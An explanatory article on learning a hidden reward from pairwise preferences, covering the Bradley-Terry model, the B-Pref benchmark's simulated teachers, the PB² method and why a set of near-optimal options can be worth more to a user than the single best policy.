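# Optimality and diversity as aims when a hidden reward is recovered from preferences

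## How is a hidden reward recovered from preferences?

Preference learning trains a computer system from judgements that one piece of its behaviour is better than another. A person watches two short clips of a robot, or reads two answers from a chatbot, and picks the better one. From many such picks, an algorithm estimates a scoring function that would account for them, and the system then trains to score well on it. To test such an algorithm, researchers often take a task whose scoring function they already know, hide that function (the *hidden reward*) from the learner, and have the learner estimate it from comparisons. This estimate is the *learned reward*.

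One aim of learning from preferences is to find the behaviour that is best under the hidden reward. The other is to find several different good behaviours and let a person choose among them. A learner can fully achieve the first aim by finding a single behaviour, which leaves the person no choice to make.

### Reward, return and policy

Take a simulated robot that has to learn to walk to the right across a screen. Many times a second its control program receives the positions and speeds of the joints and sends a force to each motor. After each of these steps the task supplies a number, the *reward*: perhaps a point for every centimetre gained, with a deduction for falling over. The sum of the rewards over a stretch of walking is the *return*. Most definitions also shrink the rewards that come later, by a discount factor γ a little below 1:

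$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)$$

Here τ is the stretch of behaviour, $s_t$ is the situation at step t, and $a_t$ is the action the robot takes in that situation. With a γ of 0.995, a point received a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.61 as much as a point received immediately.

The *policy* is the rule by which the robot chooses its actions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a function that gives the probability of each action in each situation, so a robot following one policy may act differently on two visits to the same spot. A policy is judged by its expected return, which is its return averaged over chance. An *optimal policy* is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds. Several policies can tie, which is why Skalse and colleagues often refer to a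 set of optimal policies. For example, a robot that hops and a robot that strides might cover the same distance in the same time, and a reward that counts only distance would give them the same return. If no policy can beat that return, both are optimal, and a search for an optimal policy can stop once it finds either one.

### From picks to a learned reward

The robot's trainer may have no formula for good walking but can usually tell which of two clips shows better walking. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) introduced the present form of the method for training deep neural networks from such judgements. They hired contractors to compare pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. For the walking robot, the contractors were told to choose the clip in which the robot's centre, the joint where its three limbs meet, moved to the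 right. If the clips were roughly equal on that, they were to choose the one in which the centre was higher. They could also call a tie or answer "can't tell". The average answer took three to five seconds.

Each answer carries very little information. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects such answers to numbers. Add up the learned reward over clip A and call the total $R_A$, then do the same for clip B. The model puts the probability that the person prefers A at

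$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Equal totals give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. The model was first used to describe matches between players, according to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024). Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap in points between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other.

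Fitting the learned reward means finding the scores under which the raters' actual answers look least surprising. The learned reward is itself a neural network, and training adjusts it to lower the cross-entropy loss, a sum over all the comparisons in the data:

$$\text{loss}=-\sum \big[\mu_A \log P(A\succ B)+\mu_B \log P(B\succ A)\big]$$

If the rater picked A, $\mu_A$ is 1 and $\mu_B$ is 0. If the rater called a tie, both are one half. Clips that a rater could not compare are left out of the data. Suppose the network gives A a 73% chance of being picked. The comparison then adds about 0.31 to the loss if the rater picks A and about 1.31 if the rater picks B. A confident mistake adds much more. If the network predicts a reward for A that is 5 higher than B's, a pick of B adds about 5. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression (the standard statistical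 method for yes-or-no outcomes) on reward differences.

Raters also sometimes press the wrong key. Under the formula, the chance of an error shrinks towards zero as the difference in reward between two clips grows. This isn't true of real people, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random.

Preferences don't fully determine the hidden reward. Skalse and colleagues point out that if two reward functions produce exactly the same preferences over trajectories, no amount of preference data can distinguish them. For example, adding the same constant to the reward at every step leaves every predicted preference between clips of equal length unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. This ambiguity is often harmless, because someone who wants an optimal policy needs only a learned reward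 with the same optimal policies as the hidden one. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* similarly stresses order consistency, roughly the property that the learned scores rank answers correctly, and proposes ordinary yes-or-no classifiers as another way to get it.

A correct ranking is enough to pick the best option, but it may not be enough to assemble a set of good alternatives, because that requires some idea of how much worse the runner-up is. A rater who never errs will choose a clip worth 10 over one worth 9.9 as reliably as over one worth 2. Raters who behave as the Bradley-Terry model assumes would pick the better clip only about 52% of the time in the first case and almost always in the second, so their inconsistency provides the information about margins.

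### The loop

A reward fitted once, to the flailing of an untrained robot, gives little guidance on the difference between a good gait and a very good one, since no rater has seen either. Christiano and colleagues therefore ran three processes side by side:

1. The policy acts, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards a higher return) adjusts it to earn more of the learned reward.
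2. The program cuts pairs of clips from this behaviour and sends them to a person.
3. The learned reward updates on all the comparisons so far, and the policy trains against the new version.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for methods that learn a reward from preferences, reduces the loop to two alternating steps, agent learning and reward learning.

When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start instead of alternating, performance was poor. On Pong, a video game version of table tennis, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. The learned reward had captured only part of the hidden one, and the policy had maximised that part. To choose which pairs to ask about, the team trained several copies of the reward network and picked the pairs on which the copies disagreed most, but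 in some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random.

In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues credit Riad Akrour and his co-authors with earlier using the same basic approach to learning from comparisons, on problems with four degrees of freedom and with rewards built from hand-coded features. The 2017 experiments used robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, and Atari games that the agent saw only as images. On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the hidden reward itself when the answers came from a *simulated teacher*, a program that consults the hidden reward. Human answers were typically a little less useful, though each human result rests on a single run, and for two of the tasks the rater was one of the authors. With 1,400 simulated answers, the learner did slightly better than one trained on the hidden reward, perhaps because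 the learned reward also included credit for behaviour that tends to come just before success.

Christiano and colleagues also judge success by the hidden reward: ideally, their agent would earn nearly as high a return as one trained directly on it. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) use stored recordings instead of live behaviour, but they too seek the policy with the highest expected return under the unknown true reward.

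The method is meant for tasks where nobody has a reward function to begin with. With 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, the 2017 team taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours in that time, and that the researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which produced a less elegant flip. The training loop learns a single reward and produces a single policy, which in this case repeated one kind of backflip.

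Researchers later applied the method to language models, where written answers replace the clips and the model itself is the policy. In this setting it is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) opens its chapter on reward modelling with the Bradley-Terry model and describes RLHF as now one component of post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on text. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) still treats the 2017 procedure as standard, though it fits a separate reward for each user.

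### Three things that go by the name of diversity

Researchers in this field use "diversity" to mean three things: varied options for one user to choose from, different tastes among users, and varied clips shown to a teacher during training. The tension with optimality concerns the first. The other two matter here because they affect which options a learner can find and which of those a user will want.

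A single learned reward gives each option the same score for every user, so it fits poorly when users' tastes differ. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) shows two ways this can fail. In a simulated household task, most users ranked the desk as their favourite location, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward favoured the desk even though other users preferred other locations. In another task, it averaged the rewards of users who wanted different goals. A model that also inferred which kind of user had given the answers recovered the preferences of all five users in the household task.

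Other work on tastes does produce several policies. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) calls for a set that contains the optimal policy for each distinct group, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) serves a whole population with a limited number of policies, matching every user to exactly one. The policies in such a set may differ, but each user gets only the one that the designer has picked for people like them, so the aim is still optimality for each group. Differences in taste are a reason to give one user several options when the designer does not know that user's tastes, because different options can then suit different tastes the user might have.

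People can teach a reward better when the clips they compare are varied. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) point out in *PB²* that a policy trained against the current learned reward tends to produce similar clips, and that people answer inconsistently when two clips look nearly the same. Their remedy is a population of policies that share one learned reward. One policy pursues only that reward. The others also earn a bonus for behaviour that a separate network can recognise as theirs, but they lose the bonus whenever their return drops below a set fraction of the first policy's. With simulated teachers, this population coped better with inconsistent answers than methods that train a single policy. The variety is meant to improve the estimate of the reward, and a designer could discard it once training ends. It still limits what a learner can offer later, because the learner can't reliably score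 a kind of behaviour that nobody compared. The learner will also score fine differences poorly if it has seen only coarse ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the case of a language model whose rejected answers were all obviously bad, from which the reward model may learn about format or refusals but little about subtle truthfulness.

When varied options are meant for one user, the system must still produce them after training. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, call the usual RLHF method relatively narrow because it maximises a learned reward that averages preferences. They propose that an image generator also optimise for interesting differences among its pictures, drawing on quality diversity, a family of search methods that keep the best solution found of each distinct kind. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* course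 gives a formula for the expected utility of the best option in a set, but there the set is a question put to the user to help find one best answer.

The owner of a walking robot might watch two gaits, a long stride and a quick shuffle that scores a few points lower, and choose the shuffle because it is quieter at night. The instructions to the 2017 contractors covered how far the robot moved and how high it stood, but not noise.

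## Why do benchmarks score closeness to the best behaviour?

A benchmark lets researchers compare methods from different teams on the same tasks with the same scoring rule. Preference learning for robots had no commonly adopted benchmark when Lee and colleagues released B-Pref in 2021. Other groups have since reused its simulated teachers. B-Pref's main score, the normalised return, compares the reward a learner earns with the reward it could have earned by training on the hidden reward directly. If a robot with a long stride adds a quiet shuffle that earns slightly less reward, its score can only fall.

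### Why a program answers in place of a person

Lee and colleagues write that real human feedback would be the ideal test, but they do without it for two reasons. People answer too slowly for researchers to try out many versions of an algorithm, and nobody can read a person's reward function directly, so researchers would have nothing to check the trained robot against. A program that computes its answers from a known reward gives them at once, and researchers can then measure the robot's true return.

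The size of the experiments shows how much the first reason matters. On the robot-arm tasks, a training run can use as many as 20,000 comparisons, and Lee and colleagues ran each main experiment ten times. Christiano and colleagues measured how long their contractors took to answer, and the middle of the range was four seconds. At that rate, one person would need about 220 hours to answer the comparisons for ten such runs of one method on one task.

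Earlier studies had mostly used a simulated teacher that never erred, which Lee and colleagues considered unrealistic. They therefore wrote a teacher whose flaws a researcher can switch on one at a time. The program receives two clips of equal length and adds up the hidden reward over each. It then goes through these steps:

1. If even the better clip totals less than a threshold, $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, the program discards the pair. A person might do the same on seeing nothing of the desired behaviour in either clip.
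2. If the totals differ by less than a second threshold, $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, the program reports a tie.
3. Otherwise the program draws a winner at random, using an adjusted form of the Bradley-Terry model.
4. With probability ε the program reverses its answer.

The adjusted model in the third step is

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(G_1-G_0)}},\qquad G_i=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r(s^i_t,a^i_t)$$

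Here $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$ are the two clips, and H is their length in steps. The constant β sets how consistent the answers are. At β = 0 the program tosses a coin, and as β grows without limit the better clip always wins. A γ below 1 shrinks the rewards from early in the clip, to imitate a person who remembers the end best. (In the definition of return, the discount factor works the other way and shrinks later rewards.)

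Lee and colleagues use this program to build six teachers. The first is the flawless Oracle, and each of the others departs from it in one respect:

| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0, both thresholds 0 | always picks the clip with the higher total |
| Stoc | β = 1 | often picks the worse clip when the totals are close |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | reverses one answer in ten |
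| Skip | $\delta_{\text{skip}}$ above 0 | discards pairs in which both clips are poor |
| Equal | $\delta_{\text{equal}}$ above 0 | reports a tie when the totals are close |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | judges mainly by the end of the clip |

The paper's appendix gives ε as 0 for the Mistake teacher, which would make it identical to the Oracle, so Lee and colleagues presumably used the main text's value of 0.1. For the Myopic teacher, the last seven steps of a 50-step clip carry just over half the total weight.

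Hidden rewards come in different sizes in different tasks, so a fixed threshold would be strict in one task and lenient in another. Lee and colleagues instead set both thresholds by the robot's current performance:

$$\delta=0.1\times\frac{H}{T}\times R_{\text{avg}}$$

$T$ is the number of steps in a full episode and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the robot's current average return. The threshold is therefore a tenth of the reward the robot now gets in a typical clip. As the robot improves, the Skip teacher discards clips it would have accepted earlier, and the Equal teacher treats larger differences as ties.

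All six programs base their answers on the same hidden reward and differ only in the errors they make. Anything the reward leaves out, such as how noisy a gait is at night, can't affect those answers.

### What the score measures

B-Pref has four tasks. In two, from the DeepMind Control Suite, a simulated two-legged or four-legged robot has to walk. In the other two, from Meta-world, a simulated robot arm has to press a button or sweep an object into a hole. The robots receive measurements of their own state, such as joint positions, instead of camera images, and the hidden reward gives points throughout the task.

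For the walking tasks, the score is

$$\text{normalised return}=\frac{\text{average return after learning from preferences}}{\text{average return after training on the hidden reward}}$$

Suppose a robot trained on the hidden reward earns 900 per episode, and another trained on preferences earns 810. The second robot's normalised return is 0.9. Lee and colleagues compare these scores for different numbers of preference questions, because a method that needs fewer answers takes less of a person's time. For the robot arm, they report the success rate, which is the share of attempts that complete the task as Meta-world defines it.

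The denominator is the return of another trained robot, which may fall short of the best possible, so scores can exceed 1. Shin and colleagues use a similar scale, on which a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. One of their methods scored 158.8 on a kitchen task, averaged over three runs.

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms. PrefPPO is their version of the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues, with a newer reinforcement learning algorithm. PEBBLE comes from a 2021 paper by three of the four researchers who made B-Pref. PEBBLE did better in most settings, with large leads on the robot-arm tasks. Both learned fairly well from the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers but often did poorly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers, which can prefer the worse clip. Softening the training labels to allow for errors made little difference.

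On the four-legged robot, the Equal and Skip teachers were more useful than the Oracle. The Oracle picks a winner however small the gap between two clips, whereas a tie trains the learned reward to score them alike. In another experiment on the same robot, choosing pairs on which the learned reward was uncertain led the Equal teacher to report more ties, yet the robot ended with higher returns than under the other ways of choosing pairs.

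A high score doesn't always mean that the learner recovered the hidden reward. Shin and colleagues examined benchmarks in which a robot learns from stored recordings. They replaced every reward in the recordings with zero, or with one constant, and trained as usual. With expert recordings of a simulated one-legged hopper, training with the constant gave a return of 617, compared with 572 for the true reward. They explain that many of these algorithms come close to copying the recorded behaviour, so expert recordings are enough by themselves. In a maze where the recordings showed trips to random places, the same replacement cut the return from 134.6 to between 30 and 35. They then concentrated on tasks like the maze. On tasks like the hopper, a learner could score well with a learned reward that contained no information and was useless for distinguishing good alternatives from bad ones.

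### One gait or five

The two reasons that Lee and colleagues give explain why a program answers the questions, but not why the score concerns a single policy, since a program that knows the hidden reward could also score a set of policies. B-Pref scores a single policy because it adopts reinforcement learning's aim of maximising the expected value of one number. A learner can always achieve that aim with a *deterministic* policy, which always takes the same action in the same situation.

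The argument is short when the task has finitely many situations and actions and γ is below 1. Take any optimal policy π, and let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in situation s and following π afterwards. If π chooses at random among several actions in s, its expected return from there is an average of their values, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it:

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\;\le\;\max_a Q(s,a)$$

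Always taking the action with the largest value is therefore at least as good as choosing at random. Changing an optimal policy to do this in every situation makes it deterministic and keeps it optimal. For robots, which can vary their motor forces continuously, this conclusion requires further technical conditions.

The same inequality applies to whole gaits. If a robot picks one of several gaits at the start of each episode, its average return is the average of their returns, which is at most the return of the best gait. The two are equal only if the gaits tie exactly. Dropping a gait with a lower return than the others raises the average.

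Suppose that training on the hidden reward gives a return of 1,000, and that three learners produce these gaits:

| Learner | Return of each gait | Average return | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 950 | 0.95 |
| B | 950, 950, 950, 950, 950 | 950 | 0.95 |
| C | 950, 945, 940, 935, 930 | 940 | 0.94 |

B's four extra gaits add nothing to its score. C has one gait as good as A's only gait and four alternatives within 20 points of it, yet C comes last. C's designer could raise its score to 0.95 by deleting the four alternatives.

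The Equal teacher would treat C's five gaits as ties. An episode of the walking task lasts 1,000 steps and a clip lasts 50, so C's best gait earns about 47.5 per clip and its worst about 46.5. When the average return is 940, two clips tie if their rewards differ by less than 4.7. Even a gait with a return of 860 would usually tie with the best one. Ties among the five gaits would train the learned reward to give them nearly equal scores. They would also be good evidence that the gaits are interchangeable under the hidden reward, but the learner would get no credit for keeping more than one.

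A benchmark could score the best gait in each set instead of the average. C would then tie with A and B, but it couldn't beat them if the simulated user chose by the hidden reward alone, because that user would take the gait worth 950 from any of the three sets. The extra gaits add value only if the user sometimes chooses for a reason that the learner's designer didn't know about or didn't include.

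Slower ways of pressing the button lower an arm's return, but they don't lower its success rate as long as they work. However, an arm with five reliable ways of pressing the button has the same 100% success rate as an arm with one.

### Variety as a training tool

Researchers in this field do encourage varied behaviour, usually to help the learner estimate the hidden reward. In PEBBLE, the robot explores before the teacher answers any questions. It earns a temporary reward for reaching situations unlike those it has already visited, with novelty measured by the distance to a near neighbour among them. Without this phase, the teacher would first compare clips of a robot moving at random, and those choices would give little information about the hidden reward. Once the questions begin, the policy trains on the learned reward instead. PEBBLE also rescores all the robot's stored experience each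 time the learned reward changes, so that the policy doesn't train on outdated scores.

More varied questions don't necessarily improve the result. Lee and colleagues tried choosing clip pairs to cover as much of the range of recorded behaviour as possible. On the four-legged robot, this worked no better than choosing at random and took longer to compute. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) still argue, in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, that existing methods neglect coverage, and that the range of behaviour compared limits how reliable a learned reward can be.

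PB², the method of Driss and colleagues, maintains variety for much longer. Its population has three policies in the main experiments. Driss and colleagues call the one that pursues only the learned reward the anchor, and each of the others trains on

$$\hat r(s,a)+\lambda\cdot \mathbb{1}\big[R_i\ge 0.9\,R_{\text{anchor}}\big]\cdot\log q(i\mid s)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the learned reward, and q is the probability that policy i produced situation s, as estimated by the network that tells the policies apart. The weight λ is 0.25 for the walking and running tasks and 0.5 for navigation. The bracket equals 1 when the policy's return under the learned reward is at least 90% of the anchor's, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the anchor's return is 100, a policy with a return of 88 trains on the learned reward alone until it reaches 90, while a policy with a return of 92 also trains to differ from the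 other policies.

A designer could use this rule as a working definition of a near-optimal option when deciding which behaviours to show a user. However, preferences do not determine the constant added to a learned reward, and that constant can change whether a behaviour passes. If the best return is 100, a return of 85 fails the nine-tenths test. Adding 100 to both makes them 200 and 185, and the second return then passes.

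PB² doesn't preserve the variety it creates. After each round of questions, Driss and colleagues copy the anchor's networks into the other policies and switch off the diversity term for about 5,000 steps while the population adapts to the new learned reward. In one maze experiment, only one of the three policies had found the better route after 12 comparisons. After 16, all three were heading for the same high-reward region. That is a success for a method meant to find the best route, but a user who wanted a choice of routes would have had more variety after 12 comparisons.

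The score doesn't register this loss, because Driss and colleagues judge the method by true return. Driss and colleagues prepared the current version of the paper for the Reinforcement Learning Conference of August 2026, and its navigation results, averaged over five runs, are as follows:

| Task | Comparisons | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE | RUNE | TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D Navigation | 4 | −211.3 | −405.7 | −323.6 | −359.8 | −320.5 |
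| 2D Navigation | 6 | −141.0 | −285.4 | −156.1 | −204.6 | −167.9 |
| 2D Navigation | 8 | −178.7 | −234.8 | −196.3 | −251.5 | −214.3 |
| 2D Navigation | 10 | −126.5 | −112.1 | −164.5 | −147.1 | −115.9 |
| PointMaze | 8 | 18.9 | 30.7 | 33.2 | 36.3 | 30.3 |
| PointMaze | 12 | 85.0 | 63.6 | 80.6 | 57.9 | 72.7 |
| PointMaze | 16 | 132.2 | 116.4 | 91.4 | 65.5 | 117.5 |
| PointMaze | 20 | 146.1 | 110.6 | 98.1 | 90.2 | 107.2 |

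In 2D Navigation, the agent crosses an open square, and the hidden reward is minus its distance from the goal, so values nearer zero are better. In PointMaze, the agent moves through corridors and earns more reward for following the intended route. QPA trains one policy and collects preferences about its current behaviour. RUNE directs exploration towards behaviour whose reward is uncertain. TS uses a population of policies, as PB² does, but gives each policy its own reward estimate instead of using a diversity term.

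PB² has the best average in six of the eight rows. With 10 comparisons in 2D Navigation it loses to QPA and TS, and with 8 comparisons in PointMaze it comes last. Driss and colleagues put its advantage over QPA in PointMaze at 20–30% for most budgets from 12 comparisons up, but the figures in their table work out at 34%, 14% and 32%. Results vary a great deal between runs. With 12 comparisons in PointMaze, PB² leads PEBBLE by about 4 points, but the standard deviations are 45 and 63, so that lead means very little. PB²'s clearest gain is in 2D Navigation with four comparisons.

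On the walking and running tasks, PB² and QPA did about equally well with a perfect teacher. Driss and colleagues then used a teacher that answers at random whenever two returns lie within 10% of each other. With this teacher, PB² reached a return of about 750 on the walking task, against roughly 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. They attribute the advantage to PB²'s diverse population, which they say produces clips that are easier to tell apart. But the simulated teacher compares only the clips' returns, so it would answer at random between a hop and a stride of equal return, which any person could easily tell apart. The benefit in this test must therefore come from clips that differ in return, or from wider exploration. Since all the feedback was simulated, the experiments can't show whether people would also answer more consistently.

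### One hidden reward in recent tests

Other recent robotics work also reports performance on standard tasks. *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Heo et al., 2026) reports that its method outperforms earlier ones on walking and robot-arm tasks. *OPRIDE* (Yang et al., 2026) learns from stored recordings and emphasises strong performance with fewer questions, including on navigation tasks. PB² is the clearest recent example of the B-Pref design, in which each task has one hidden reward, a simulated teacher answers according to that reward, and performance is measured in true return.

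Even a test with "diverse" teachers may contain only one hidden reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, Xue, An and colleagues (2023) simulated 100 annotators for each task. The annotators differed in randomness, short-sightedness, threshold for calling a tie, and rate of mistakes (up to 20%), but they all judged by the same true reward. The proposed method stops conflicting answers from making the learned reward fluctuate, with the goal of returning PEBBLE to the performance it reaches with a perfect teacher. Smoothing out disagreement makes sense when every disagreement is an error, but if some annotators had preferred a different gait, it could have removed that preference too.

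*Best Policy Learning From Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies how to identify the single best policy from comparisons. The intended application is post-training for language models and other generative models, including for conversations of several turns. The learner starts from stored preferences, which may be biased or come from a rater of limited competence, and then collects new ones through "pure exploration", where only the quality of the policy it finally selects matters, not the reward it collects while learning.

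Agnihotri and colleagues study a learning problem rather than propose a benchmark for assistants that must work out what a particular user values. Such a benchmark could follow B-Pref's plan by giving a simulated user one hidden utility function (a score for how much the user values each outcome), letting the assistant ask questions, and comparing the utility of its final recommendation with the highest available. An assistant that found three excellent flats for a tenant would then score no higher than one that found only the best of the three.

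### Tasks with one agreed goal

Scoring closeness to the best behaviour is the right test when everyone concerned agrees on the goal and nobody will choose between the results. In one task used by Shin and colleagues, for example, the learner directs merging traffic at a simulated motorway junction so that as much as possible gets through. The junction needs only one controller, just as a robot arm that has to press a button needs only one way to do it. In such cases, a single score also makes algorithms quick to compare and the comparisons easy to interpret.

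Even when people agree on the goal of a task, different tasks can have different goals. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 random episodes of a cart with a pole hinged to it, then used the recordings to train three behaviours: balancing the pole, spinning it clockwise and spinning it anticlockwise. In episodes of 200 steps, the trained policies balanced the pole for 111 steps on average, spun it clockwise for 128 and spun it anticlockwise for 190, compared with about 23, 71 and 72 steps in the recordings. Shin and colleagues call the tasks open-ended because one set of recordings can serve several goals, but each goal has its own policy and its own measure of success.

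A known goal also lets researchers test with real people. Shin and colleagues asked six participants to teach an agent to reach a set location in a maze. The best version of their method scored 122.6, against 134.6 for training on the true reward. All six also taught the agent to circle an open maze anticlockwise, with nearly identical results. Because the researchers had chosen both goals, they could judge success without knowing what the participants themselves wanted.

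B-Pref's walking tasks are a less clear case. According to Driss and colleagues, the hidden rewards in this family of tasks combine aims such as moving forward above a set speed with penalties for motor use, and the walking robots also earn reward for staying upright. Everyone may agree that a robot should move forward without falling over, but several gaits can do that almost equally well, and the robot's owner may still care which one it uses.

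## When is a set of options worth more than the single best one?

A set of options is worth more than the best single option when users know something about their own wishes that the system hasn't inferred. They can then pick the option that suits them instead of relying on the system's guess. The gain depends on how often that guess would be wrong and how much worse off a wrong guess would leave the user.

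### The value of one option and of a set

Suppose a system can offer three options, A, B and C. It serves two types of user and can't tell which type the present user belongs to. The table gives each option's *utility* for each type, meaning how much that type of user values it:

| Option | Type 1 (probability 0.6) | Type 2 (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
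| B | 9.5 | 2 | 6.5 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 5.4 |

The last column averages the utilities, weighted by the probability of each type. If w stands for a type of user and u(x; w) for the utility of option x to that type, then

$$EU(x)=\sum_w P(w)\,u(x;w)$$

For A this gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, so a system that can offer only one option should offer A.

Now let the system offer a set S, from which the user takes the option they like best. The *set value* is the expected utility of the option they take:

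$$V(S)=\sum_w P(w)\,\max_{x\in S}u(x;w)$$

A and B have the highest expected utilities, but together they are worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, the same as A alone, because type 1 would take A anyway and type 2 dislikes both. A and C together are worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6, although C has the lowest expected utility of the three.

An option therefore adds value to a set only through the users who prefer it to everything already there. For a new option x, the gain is

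$$V(S\cup\{x\})-V(S)=\sum_w P(w)\,\max\Big(0,\;u(x;w)-\max_{y\in S}u(y;w)\Big)$$

Adding C to A gains 0.4 × (9 − 2) = 2.8, and adding B gains nothing. If the system were certain that the user was of type 1, A alone would be worth 10, and so would either pair. Whenever the reward is known, adding options to the best one gains nothing, because no other option gives the user more.

Price and Messinger (2005), in *Optimal Recommendation Sets*, used the same criterion to choose what a shop should recommend. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, call it the expected utility of selection and rework one of Price and Messinger's examples. A shop sells four laptops. Half its customers are video editors, who care only about processor speed, and half are travelling executives, who care only about battery life. Two laptops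 are moderate in both respects, and each has an expected utility of 0.55. The other two are excellent in one respect and terrible in the other, and each has an expected utility of 0.525. The two moderate laptops have a set value of 0.6, the lowest of any pair, and the two extreme ones have a set value of 1.0, the highest.

If users picked at random, ranking options by expected utility would give the best set. Viappiani and Boutilier show that the value of a set is then the average of its members' expected utilities. The normalised return of a robot's gaits is also an average, so for five gaits it gives their value to an owner who picks one at random.

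Set value also requires utilities that are comparable between users. Adding a constant to all of one type's utilities raises every set's value equally, so it doesn't affect which set is best, but multiplying them can. If type 2's utilities were tripled, C would become the best single option, with an expected utility of 12.6 compared with A's 8.4. Choices made without error show each user's ranking but not this common scale, so a designer has to decide how much one user's loss counts against another's gain.

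### Where the value comes from

In the example, the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 could describe the system's doubt about one user's reward. After a few comparisons, several reward functions may fit the user's answers about equally well. More questions can reduce this doubt, which makes offering a choice less valuable.

The same numbers could describe differences among customers. If 60% of customers are type 1 and the system has to show everyone the same page, A and C are still the best pair. More comparisons from the whole population would only make the 60% estimate more precise. The system would instead have to find out which type the current customer is.

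A set of options can also be worth more than the best one when the reward omits something the user cares about. Suppose a robot has two gaits with returns of 950 and 940, and its owner also cares about noise, which the reward ignores. Each gait is equally likely to be quiet, which adds 20 to its value for the owner, or loud, which subtracts 20, independently of the other. The better gait alone is worth 950 on average. In a quarter of cases it is loud and the other is quiet, so an owner who can choose gains 30 by switching. The second gait therefore adds 7.5 on average. It would add nothing if both gaits always made the same amount of noise, or if its return were 910 or lower. A designer who sets the margin for near-optimal options should therefore consider how much the omitted factors could matter to the user. Asking a simulated teacher more questions wouldn't reveal these factors.

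Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, built a method around the preferences that shoppers leave unstated. In example-critiquing, a shopper looks at a few products and responds with remarks such as "cheaper" or "closer to the centre", which the system adds to its model of what the shopper wants. Shoppers often don't mention a preference until they see a product that makes it relevant. In the paper's example, a student has asked only for a low rent, but she would also like an unfurnished place within ten minutes of the university.

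| Option | Rent (francs) | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished | Score as a suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | room | 17 | yes | shown already |
| 2 | 500 | room | 32 | yes | 0.125 |
| 3 | 600 | apartment | 14 | no | 0.451 |
| 4 | 600 | studio | 5 | no | 0.494 |
| 5 | 650 | apartment | 32 | no | 0 |
| 6 | 700 | studio | 2 | yes | 0.025 |
| 7 | 800 | apartment | 7 | no | 0 |

The cheapest room best matches what she has said. Option 5 differs from it in every respect, so a system that selected only for contrast would show option 5 next. But anyone who prefers an unfurnished apartment would do better with option 3, which is cheaper and nearer.

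Viappiani and colleagues instead look for options that aren't the best match now but would probably become serious candidates if the student stated one more preference. They assume a 50% chance that she cares about each of the three other attributes. If she does, the studio in option 4 has a 0.5 chance of beating both cheaper options on type, 0.2 on distance and 0.5 on furnishing. Its score is the chance that at least one of these happens:

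$$1-(1-0.5\times0.5)(1-0.5\times0.2)(1-0.5\times0.5)\approx0.494$$

The studio ranks first, and it is also the home the student would choose if she saw everything. When the method can make several suggestions, it adds them one at a time, each time choosing the option that most raises the chance that at least one will become a serious candidate. This score measures how likely a suggestion is to matter but not how much she would gain from it, so it only approximates set value.

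In simulations with 160 real student lodgings, this method uncovered more of the simulated users' hidden preferences than showing a varied selection of the 20 best matches. Showing lodgings with extreme attributes was only slightly better than showing random ones. The method relies on users stating a hidden preference whenever a suggestion makes it worthwhile, and the simulated users always did this. But Viappiani and colleagues also found a benefit in a study with 40 people.

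### One film for every mood

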